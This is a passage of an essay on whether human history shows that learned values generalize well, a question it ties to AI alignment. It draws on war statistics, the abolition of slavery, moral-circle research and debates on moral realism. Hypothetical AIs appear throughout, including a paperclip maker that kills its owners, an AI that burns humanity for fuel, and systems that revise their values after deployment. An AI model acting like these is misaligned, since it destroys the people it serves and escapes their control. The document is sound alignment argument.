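so conflicts ten times as deadly are still about a fifth as common. Taken literally, a distribution with *ξ* above 1 has an infinite average. No war can kill more people than there are, so Cirillo and Taleb built that limit into their model. The average they then estimated, with deaths scaled to today's population, was roughly two to three times the average in the historical records. The wars that have happened so far probably understate how bad wars can be.

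Conflicts that killed at least five million people began about 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is

e^(−60/93) ≈ 52%

Scaling past deaths to today's population shortens the average gap between large conflicts to 35 years, but the chance of going 60 years without one is still about 18%. Cirillo and Taleb also found that the gaps between large conflicts since 1500 are consistent with a constant rate of conflict. They conclude that statistics can't support the claim that war has declined, though they accept that the same data don't rule out a change.

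In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated how long the peace since the Second World War would have to last before it counted as a trend. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) explains the method, which uses 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A war counts as large if it was among the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
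|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping the date of each war and drawing its size at random from the sizes of all 95 wars. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so chance alone often produces a peace like the present one. When Clauset extended the simulations into the future, the postwar pattern had to continue for about another century before it stood out from chance at the usual 95% level. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. Nautilus gives the range as 100 to 140 years and adds that the time might be shorter in a model that includes information about who fights and why.

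Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat objected to such arguments, saying that nobody should conclude that nothing changed without directly comparing the periods before and after the war (recounted in Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*). Clauset's counts allow a rough comparison. If the rate of large wars never changed, each of the 24 had a 64 in 181 chance of falling in the later period, and the probability that five or fewer fell there is about 10%.

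That is much lower than 62%, because Clauset counts quiet stretches that begin in any year. Clauset's figure is appropriate for someone who chose the 1940s only after noticing the peace that followed, but someone who would have chosen them anyway, because nuclear weapons appeared then, has some reason to prefer the lower figure. Neither result meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

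Fagan and colleagues used an algorithm to find dates of change rather than choosing one themselves. It splits a series wherever the split best describes the data, with a penalty for each extra split. It found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and around 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports a best estimate of 1950 from another method, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. At Pinker's suggestion, that work also looked at how often certain words appear in books, but combining the two kinds of data requires the strong assumption that writing and killing changed at the same time.

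Even if violence did decline from around 1950, that would be weak evidence that values improved, because the great powers acquired nuclear weapons at about that time and had good reason to fear a war with each other.

### How readily states use force

Braumoeller, whose 2019 book *Only the Dead* was partly a response to Pinker, thought deaths per head were a poor measure of how warlike states are. He told National Geographic that almost anything states do will seem to decline when divided by population, because population has grown so fast. Clauset similarly argues that dividing by world population assumes that doubling the number of Canadians would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Deaths per head are a good measure of the danger an average person faces, but premise 3 concerns what the powerful choose to do, so how often they use force when they could matters more.

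Braumoeller divided the number of violent clashes between states by the number of pairs of states that could have fought. For each possible turning point, he compared the rates before and after it, then shuffled the data thousands of times to see how large a difference chance would produce. He found no general decline over two centuries, and possibly a gradual rise until the end of the Cold War, when the rate fell by more than half. He called that drop an enormous change. But when he simply counted wars between states, colonial wars and wars between non-state groups, he found no change in the total at any point in 200 years.

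Braumoeller also found no decline in how deadly wars become. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has about a 50% chance of becoming as deadly for soldiers as the 1990 Iraq War, which killed 20,000 to 35,000 of them, and a 2% chance of matching the First World War. If people go on fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that in the next hundred years one of them will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. Because medicine has improved, soldiers now survive many wounds and infections that would have killed them in 1815, so if wars are still as deadly, armies may be trying to kill more people than before.

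If leaders became more horrified as deaths mounted, the largest wars should tend to wind down. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. A war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the next year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars did tend to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating. The data include only 18 wars between states that lasted more than a year. Exhaustion could also explain why the civil wars calmed down as well as horror could.

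### The record through 2025

The political scientist Dan Reiter was more hopeful in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), his review of Braumoeller's book. He observed that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and that the world had not had such a long break since before Napoleon. He thought Pinker might have been right about the causes of peace, just too early. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

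The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the latest full year with figures (*UCDP*, 2026). That is the most in any year since 1946, when its data begin. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

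Other counts differ. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), puts the total above 255,000 deaths, even though PRIO uses Uppsala's data. PRIO's own news report gives 245,000. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates 238,000 deaths, slightly fewer than in 2024, and counts six conflicts between states.

Uppsala's total is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people. Battle deaths alone were about 1.9 per 100,000, roughly six times Pinker's figure for 2005 but far below the rates of the world wars. Neither 60 good years nor a few bad ones are enough to establish a long-term trend in war deaths.

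The killing of civilians in Sudan bears more directly on premise 3, because people in a captured city can't threaten their captors the way an opposing army can, and have little protection apart from their captors' values. In 2025 a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher and reportedly massacred civilians on a huge scale. Largely because of this, worldwide deaths from what Uppsala calls one-sided violence rose more than fivefold to about 76,500, the highest number since the Rwandan genocide in 1994.

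### The moral circle

Death counts don't show whom people cared about. The *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts as mattering for their own sake. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Gwern points out in *The Narrowing Circle* that Singer's book opens with a passage from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote that concern spreads from the family to a class, a nation, all of humanity and finally animals.

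Singer argued that evolution gave people concern for relatives and neighbours, and that reasoning then widened that concern. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else. So they look for reasons others can accept, and those reasons apply to everyone in the same position. If a woman says others shouldn't hurt her because she can suffer, she needs a reason to ignore a stranger who can suffer too. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go.

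This would support premise 3, because a more intelligent mind could follow the reasoning further. But this holds only if the reasoner has to answer to others or cares about being consistent, and a ruler whom nobody can question may never feel the need to justify anything.

In 2016 the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which is meant to measure how widely a person's moral concern extends. It lists 30 beings and things, among them relatives, foreigners, murderers, chimpanzees and coral reefs. Respondents place each one in an inner circle of concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside (0), so totals run from 0 to 90. People with higher scores said they were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental causes ahead of their own interests.

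Adam Waytz and colleagues reported seven studies in 2019 on how concern differs between American liberals and conservatives. In one, participants divided 100 "moral units" among 16 categories, from immediate family to everything in existence. Conservatives gave relatively more to people close to them, and liberals gave relatively more to distant people and nonhumans. Because the total was fixed, giving more to one category meant giving less to others, so the task measures how people divide their concern but not how much they have. Crimston's scale has the opposite problem, since respondents can put all 30 entries in the inner circle without having to choose among them.

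A 2023 study by Kelly Kirkland and colleagues used Crimston's approach with nearly 8,000 people in 36 countries. People had smaller moral circles where they trusted others less, saw more inequality and felt that society was breaking down. Official measures of income inequality were not linked to circle size. The study covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether moral circles are growing.

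Opinion polls provide some evidence that values have changed. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Some respondents may have hidden their real opinion from the interviewer, but a change that large almost certainly includes a change in values. Most of the people who changed their minds had to sacrifice little to do so.

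### Who has dropped out of the circle

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues that the circle of moral concern seems to have expanded only because people forget who used to be inside it. Ancient Greeks consulted the gods on matters of state and gave them food, property and works of art. Families in many societies fed their dead, tended their graves and held land in trust for descendants not yet born. Today courts set aside the wishes of the dead, and most people can't name their great-grandparents. Gwern also counts prisoners, whom American prisons often keep in solitary confinement, and fetuses among those now left out, though attitudes to abortion and infanticide have shifted over the centuries without a clear trend.

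The gods are the weakest example. People who stop sacrificing to Apollo have usually stopped believing in him, which changes their view of the facts but not whom they would care about if he existed. Gwern cites a similar argument from C. S. Lewis that people who stop executing witches only because they no longer believe in them have made no moral advance. But the same argument weakens many examples of expanding moral concern. A slaveholder who freed his slaves after learning that Africans felt grief as he did might also have changed only his factual beliefs.

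The dead and prisoners are harder to dismiss, because nobody doubts that great-grandparents existed or that prisoners suffer. Someone who believes that only living beings have interests can leave out the dead without becoming less kind, but that belief gives no reason to leave out prisoners. Northern Europe used little torture before Roman rule, adopted it under Rome, mostly abandoned it, revived it along with Roman law and then abolished it again. A history of gains and losses like this looks like progress mainly to people who share the values it ends with.

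In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain why moral concern both widens and narrows. They think evolution gave people a flexible moral psychology that responds to signs of danger. People tend to become hostile to outsiders who seem to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce resources, but they can include more outsiders when they are safe and prosperous. On this view, inclusive morality depends on favorable conditions, and people can lose it again. Politicians can narrow moral concern even without a real threat, by calling a minority vermin or invaders.

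On this theory, an all-powerful person might become more generous, since nobody could threaten her. But the effect depends on whether she feels threatened, and many rulers have imagined plots against them. The theory also describes a response that evolved in people, so an AI with learned values might not share it.

### Three explanations of the abolition of slavery

Even where treatment of the weak clearly improved, the improvement could have different causes. As with farm animals, an exploiter weighs her gain *b* against the harm *h* times the weight *w* she gives it. But a human victim can also make her lose *r* in return, so she stops when

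*wh* + *r* ≥ *b*

She may stop because her values changed and *w* rose. Institutions or new wealth may have lowered *b*, so that she gives up less by acting decently. Or the victims may have gained enough power to raise *r*. Historians have found evidence for all three explanations in the end of Atlantic slavery.

Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 is the strongest evidence that values changed. In 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade, and most had nothing to gain from ending it. The historian Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still profitable and that the sugar colonies were as valuable to Britain as ever. Britain then used its navy to suppress other countries' slave trades. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the whole effort cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income each year for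 60 years, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives. The captives on the ships could not have forced Britain to do this. Kaufmann and Pape attribute much of the policy to a fairly small group of religious reformers whose votes governments needed, so the values behind it may have been those of a well-placed minority.

The historian Eric Williams made the classic case that abolition had come to require little economic sacrifice. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that the British sugar colonies declined after American independence and that industrialists no longer wanted to protect them from competition. Drescher's figures are a serious problem for this account of 1807, but it works better for 1833, when the colonies mattered less to the economy and Parliament voted to abolish slavery itself in most of the empire. Parliament also paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's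 yearly spending, and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. The payment made emancipation cheaper for slaveholders, but taxpayers' willingness to bear it is also some evidence that their values had changed.

Judicial torture may have ended partly because it became unnecessary. The legal historian John Langbein argued that European courts had needed confessions because their rules required near-certain proof for the most serious punishments. Once judges could impose lesser punishments on weaker evidence, they had less reason to use torture.

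C. L. R. James's *The Black Jacobins* (1938) shows how enslaved people forced abolition themselves. In 1791 they rose up in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and by 1793 French officials there had declared them free, largely because the officials needed their help in a war. France abolished slavery in all its colonies the next year. In 1802 Napoleon sent armies to regain control of Saint-Domingue and Guadeloupe. The army in Guadeloupe won, and slavery returned there until 1848. The army in Saint-Domingue lost to the former slaves and to yellow fever, and the colony became independent as Haiti. Napoleon was behind both expeditions, so the people of Haiti stayed free because they were able to defeat him.

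Resistance by enslaved people also helped end slavery in the British Empire and the United States. As many as 60,000 enslaved people joined a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, which persuaded many in Britain that slavery could not safely continue. During the American Civil War, as W. E. B. Du Bois emphasised in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), enslaved people left the plantations in huge numbers, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. But revolts had failed to end slavery for thousands of years. Spartacus's rebellion against Rome, for example, made no lasting difference to slavery. The later revolts probably succeeded partly because many free people had already come to think slavery was wrong.

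Declining violence and widening moral concern support premise 3 only if they came from a change in the values of the powerful. If people treat others better only because doing so now requires less sacrifice, they may be no better than before. If the weak forced the powerful to treat them better, this history counts against the premise, because people could not force an AI with unlimited power over them to do anything.

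The British campaign against slavery is the best evidence for changed values, but even it supports the premise less than it seems to. Most of the petitioners owned no slaves. They and Parliament overruled the slaveholders, who had the most direct power over other people and mostly fought to keep it. American slaveholders, whose business was still profitable in 1860, went to war. An AI that nobody could overrule would be like a slaveholder whom Parliament could not overrule.

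In the second half of the eighteenth century, Quakers in Pennsylvania persuaded one another that slavery was a sin, and many bore the expense of freeing the people they owned. Their learned values led them to give up power over the weak that they could have kept profiting from. But in 1776 their yearly meeting decided to expel members who refused to free their slaves, so even the Quakers did not rely on conscience alone.

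## Whether judging human values by human standards is circular

Most people today think the Quakers who freed their slaves had better values than the planters who fought to keep theirs. But people today learned their values in a world where the opponents of slavery had won. If the planters had won, more people might now think well of them. Under premise 4, calling human values good means more than that they are ours, so its defenders need a reason to think the judgement in favour of the Quakers reflects more than which side won.

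Critics say the argument from humans is circular. Someone who says that human values generalized well is using human values to judge human values, and any mind that kept its values could say the same.

### A paperclip maker reviews its history

A hypothetical AI learns its values in a stationery factory, where it is rewarded for filling paperclip orders. At first it stops work when the day's orders are complete, and it lets people use good steel for staples. Later it comes to care about paperclips in other warehouses, then on other continents. By the time it cares about all the paperclips that could ever exist, it has turned the factory's owners into paperclips.

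When this AI looks back, it sees steady moral progress. It thinks it once cared about too few paperclips and tolerated waste, but had the right basic values and learned to apply them more consistently. It concludes that its values generalized well. If a human objected, it could answer that they were judging by human standards.

A participant in a forum debate about human values put the charge more exactly, arguing that we know what human learning supposedly aimed at only from how people behave, so it is no surprise that their behaviour matches the aim. The participant compared this to a card trick with nothing to explain, in which a magician asks someone to pick a card, looks at it, and announces that it is the one he wanted them to pick.

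The participant also complained that an optimist can explain away any human trait:

| | Common trait | Rare trait |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Empathy shows that values generalized well | Boundless compassion is more than anyone should expect |
| Bad | Selfishness is a normal part of human values | Psychopathy is an exception, so most people turned out well |

The charge of circularity is overstated if it means that people always approve of themselves. Many people think they are too selfish, and humanity's treatment of farm animals is very bad by standards that many humans hold. But the paperclip maker can criticize itself too, for example for using steel to make staples. Self-criticism is much better at revealing that a mind has failed to live up to its values than at revealing that those values are wrong.

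### Why drift looks like progress

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI and ethics, once proposed trying to make choices that would still look good after much moral progress. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, he describes the common objection that future generations will judge us harshly, as we judge the past, but that the changes in values are "just random changes" and nobody is getting any better.

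A simple model shows why random changes would look like progress. Describe a society's moral attitudes by *d* numbers, such as how strongly it favours mercy, chastity or obedience to parents. In each generation, every number moves up or down at random, with a mean change of zero and a variance of *σ*². The changes are independent of one another. After *t* generations, the variances have added up, so each attitude has an expected squared change of *σ*²*t*. Adding the *d* attitudes together gives the expected squared distance between the society of *t* generations ago and today's:

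E[*D*²] = *dσ*²*t*

With ten attitudes and *σ* = 1, this is 10*t*.

| Generations ago | Expected squared distance from today | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 500 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 31.6 |

At 25 years to a generation, classical Greece was about 100 generations ago. If attitudes only drift at random, someone who ranks past societies by how closely they agree with her will, on average, rank each earlier age below the next, even though nothing has improved. Individual histories can differ, but if the changes are normally distributed, the society of 100 generations ago is further from today's than the society of 50 generations ago in about 93% of histories. Drift looks like progress more reliably when we compare more attitudes. With only one attitude, the figure would be about 65%.

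Distance is the same in both directions, so an ancient Greek who could watch the next 100 generations would see a long decline.

This shows that we would probably find the past worse than the present whether or not anything had improved, so finding it worse is very weak evidence of improvement. It doesn't show that moral attitudes drift at random. Defenders of premise 4 need a standard that a mind could fail even while keeping its values.

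### Moral truth

*Moral realists* believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If that is true, the paperclip maker is mistaken. But realists still need some way to tell that human values are closer to the truth than the paperclip maker's.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that values have historically moved in a liberal direction on one issue after another, and in nearly every country. By liberal he means recognizing people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. He thinks this happened because people have slowly discovered moral truths, much as they discover mathematical truths.

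Huemer says that anyone who uses their culture's moral beliefs to show that the culture understands morality is "bootstrapping". He therefore relies on the direction of change, which a historian could describe without approving of it. His list covers nine issues, including war, slavery, torture and women's suffrage. If attitudes on each had moved at random, the chance of all nine moving the same way would be 1 in 256.

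That figure wrongly assumes that the issues are independent and that nobody chose them after seeing the result. Someone who comes to believe in equality will probably change her mind about suffrage and segregation together. A list that included chastity, care for second cousins and respect for the dead would look less like movement in one direction.

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that there is a trend but thinks wealth explains it better. *Testing Moral Progress* reports that one of the two main ways in which national values differ is closely linked to average wealth. Nations acquire more of the values linked to wealth as they get richer, and they do so suddenly when their wealth jumps. Within a nation, however, richer people do not hold these values more strongly. The slow discovery of moral truths could not explain much of the difference between rich and poor countries at any one time,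 because people could learn those truths from other countries.

Hanson adds that a rational learner's opinions should not follow a steady trend. If she could predict that she would be more opposed to slavery next year, she should already be more opposed to it now. So unpredictable change is not a sure sign of drift, because ideal learning would also produce it. But ideal learning about a fixed truth must eventually slow down as less remains to discover, whereas drift can continue at the same rate forever. Huemer thinks moral change has sped up in the past two centuries. That fits his account only if people have recently had much more relevant experience or thought much harder about morality.

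*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) also argues that the history better fits the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths. None of this shows that liberal values are mistaken, and wealth might even help people see moral truths by making them less afraid. But if wealth would have produced the same values whether or not they were true, their spread is little evidence for them.

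### Evolutionary debunking

Realists also face a difficulty about where values come from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

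Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after = odds before × P(belief | true) / P(belief | false)

The pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Having the belief is therefore equally probable in either case, so it is no evidence that the belief is true and doesn't change the odds.

An *evolutionary debunking argument* applies this reasoning to values. In the best-known version, the philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection strongly shaped what people value. Selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped. For example, parents who felt a duty to their own children would have left more descendants whether or not such a duty existed. It would be a remarkable coincidence if values formed this way matched moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

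Premise 1 does not block the argument. If selection shaped the reward circuits, the values people learn from them also come from a process that could work without finding moral truths.

Some debunking arguments target only particular values. According to Dale and Saad, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. François Jaquet argues that it undermines the habit of ranking humans above other animals. These arguments could make premise 4 more plausible, because they offer a way to correct some values without rejecting all of them. But their proponents have to justify debunking only those values, and critics say the same reasoning easily extends to beliefs that nobody wants to give up.

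Street's own solution is *constructivism*, the view that moral facts depend on the attitudes people start with and what follows from those attitudes. Etiquette is similar. Different customs would have made different rules correct, so nobody worries that we have missed the true ones. Constructivism preserves moral knowledge but gives premise 4 only modest support. A person can be wrong about what her values imply, so "good" means more than "what I want now". But a species with a different history would have different moral facts, and the same could be said of the paperclip maker.

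### Agreement after reflection

Someone who doesn't believe in independent moral truths can still say that values are good if people would keep them after long and careful reflection. This assumes that reflection improves values and that people who start with different values would end up with similar ones.

Reflection is at least different from the passage of time. In the discussion of Karnofsky's ideas, one reader pointed out that a person's future self might have spent the intervening years absorbing propaganda. The reader thought it was usually reasonable to trust one's own future judgement, but much less reasonable to trust a future society's. The reader worried about a version of Goodhart's law, in which norms spread because they sound good or bring status, even when they don't help people live well.

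Human values do fairly well if we judge them by whether they hold up under reflection, since many people who think hard about cruelty end up more opposed to it. But an AI that values paperclips would also do well, because a thousand years of reflection would probably make it better at valuing them. Agreement among humans would show that we share a starting point, which is useful to know but is not an outside check on our values.

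### The judgement of our ancestors

One outside check is whether people in the past would endorse what their descendants became. This check treats the earlier people's values as the target and measures how well later generations kept to them. Passing is not guaranteed, because a mind can fail the test while still approving of itself.

Judged by their ancestors' values, humans today have a mixed record. A village woman in thirteenth-century England would be delighted that most children now survive and that murder is much rarer. She would probably be appalled that most of her descendants never pray for her soul, and she might not care much about democracy. If she thought it right to burn heretics, few people today would accept her as the final judge, and in overruling her they would be using their own standards again.

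Some defenders of moral progress reply that later values grew out of earlier ones. They compare this change to a society of chess players, some of whom are unhappy with the rules. The players adopt a few rules from poker, find that these work better for most of them, and adopt more. They never arbitrarily declare that poker is superior. The Quakers, for example, turned against slavery by arguing from a religion they already had.

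This is better evidence than our approval, because the Quakers' earlier beliefs gave them reasons to change. But it is not enough that each generation accepts the next, because many small changes can add up to values the first generation would have rejected. In the drift model, neighbouring generations are only 10 units of squared distance apart, while the first and last of 100 generations are 1,000 apart.

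### The judgement of those affected

Another check is to ask the people and animals affected by others' actions. Enslaved people objected to slavery without needing to learn modern values, and they resisted it for thousands of years before abolitionists had much influence. Conquered peoples also had their own reasons for not wanting to be conquered. The paperclip maker fails this test because it turns the factory's owners into paperclips against their will.

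Humanity's record is mixed by this standard. The end of Atlantic slavery looks like a large improvement. Factory farming looks like a disaster, at least if the hens' interests count morally and what they struggle to avoid is evidence of what is bad for them. The victims of colonial rule would also judge their rulers much more harshly than those rulers judged themselves.

Consulting those affected assumes that their interests matter, which the paperclip maker would not accept. It also does not settle how to weigh conflicting interests, such as those of slaveholders and enslaved people over abolition. The standard therefore takes in more perspectives, but people still have to decide whose interests count and how much. Its advantage is that the powerful are not the only judges of their own conduct.

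### Predictions fixed in advance

We can also specify what progress would look like before examining the evidence. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel outlines such a test in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), which would score cultures from −1 to +1 on 26 values over centuries or millennia. If history tends toward a correct value of, say, +0.8, cultures that start near it should stay close, and cultures that start at −0.6 should slowly move toward it, with some setbacks. If values drift, no score should be especially hard to leave, and trends should run in both directions.

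The drift model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose two societies begin with the same ten attitudes and then change independently. Under pure drift, their expected squared distance is 2*dσ*²*t*, which reaches 2,000 after 100 generations. Now suppose that each attitude also moves 5% of the way toward a fixed value in each generation. The distance levels off at

2*dσ*² / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 205

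A historian could look for convergence in values without deciding which values are good. But societies don't change independently. They trade with, copy and conquer one another, which can bring their values together without any pull toward moral truth. Hanson also doubts that the range of moral opinion is narrower now than thousands of years ago. He thinks values have changed rather than converged.

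A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that drift might have momentum, so that a random change in one direction makes another change in the same direction more likely. A historian could easily mistake this for a lasting trend. Schwitzgebel agreed and thought comparing cultures would therefore be more informative.

Nobody has carried out the survey yet. Even a clear trend would show only that history has a direction. Schwitzgebel credits the philosopher François Kammerer with the point that capitalism might produce a trend that isn't a moral one.

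Predictions could also be about people's basic motives. One optimist in the forum debate argued that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who understood the human reward system would have correctly predicted empathy within the group, love of children and a desire for revenge. The optimist's opponent replied that these predictions would have come true because such motives helped people keep their influence, and that the same reasoning is little help in predicting the motives of someone whose influence is already secure. The predictions also show only that human motives are stable, not that they are good, since the desire for revenge is one of them.

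### A standard wider than human taste

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they judge the future only by what present-day humans happen to like. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they answer people who see nothing wrong with AI replacing humanity. Richard Sutton, for example, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

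Yudkowsky and Soares say they hold *cosmopolitan* values. They care about the welfare of all minds, including non-biological minds whose values are nothing like ours. They would welcome a future full of strange alien civilizations, and they think fixing humanity's present values in place forever would be dystopian. They object to building superintelligence soon because they think most possible minds would not share this tolerance. Such a mind could use up the resources every other civilization needs, so people who want a diverse future cannot give it absolute power.

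Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns everyone on Earth for fuel, destroys young alien civilizations, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that no conscious being watches. The shows are extremely complex, and no two of the puppets' speeches are alike. But complexity and variety are not enough to make this future good, because nobody is there to enjoy it.

The same parable contains a good statement of the charge of circularity. One engineer doubts that an AI would be obsessed with one thing, and another replies that humans would look obsessed to a mind that wanted only titanium cubes. We would turn one galaxy after another into happy civilizations and never spare one for cubes. The lives in those galaxies would all seem the same to that mind, even though we would find them wonderfully varied.

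This is a problem for premise 2 as well as premise 4, because what counts as an extreme partly depends on who is judging. Humans do in fact want many things, but it is humans who judge that the differences among those things are the ones that matter.

The cosmopolitan standard avoids the crudest form of circularity, since it can condemn what most humans do and approve of minds that are nothing like theirs. Still, only some humans hold it, and the cube maker would reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the cube maker to agree, because they are arguing with people who say they care about minds in general, and those people should count an empty universe as a loss.

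### What a designer needs

A designer who wants AI to be good by human standards can accept nearly all of these criticisms. The designer only needs to know whether learning can produce values that humans approve of, and many people have such values. The circularity is harmless for this purpose because the designer doesn't have to prove that human standards are correct. When humans judge an AI, they are judging a mind other than their own, so it doesn't matter that the paperclip maker approves of itself.

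This is the strongest reply to the charge, but the designer still has to say which human standards she means. Dale and Saad point out that an AI could follow people's present preferences, the preferences they would have if they were better informed, or the result of a fair procedure such as a vote. Debunking arguments could affect each of these. People might give up some of their values after learning where they came from, or decide that prejudiced preferences should not count in the vote.

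The arguments could also change the AI, even if they are unsound. Dale and Saad warn that a system that first encounters them after release might revise values that had seemed safe in training. A very capable system probably couldn't be taught to ignore the arguments, and training it to accept them all would quickly ruin its values. If developers removed the arguments from its training data, it might notice the gap and infer that someone was hiding something. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence, so that no single argument can overturn all of the system's values.

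Accepting this reply also means dropping any claim that human values kept matching an earlier target. "Generalized well" normally means that a learner did what someone intended in situations the training had not covered. Nobody intended human values. People do not pursue genetic fitness for its own sake, and their ancestors would endorse only part of what they became. The remaining claim is that learning produced certain values and that the people who have them mostly like them.

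That is much less than a designer wants, because she has to choose her target before training begins. She is like the thirteenth-century villager, who could only hope that her descendants would still care about what she cared about. We are like the descendants, who can easily be satisfied with the result.

Parents are closer to designers, since they know what they want their children to value and live to see how the children turn out. Many are fairly pleased with the result, but parents and children share genes and a culture. Even if each generation's values closely match the last, small changes can add up to a large one over many generations. If every generation kept 95% of what the previous one valued, only about 8% of the original values would remain after 50 generations. AI systems that train their successors could go through 50 generations in far less time than humans would.
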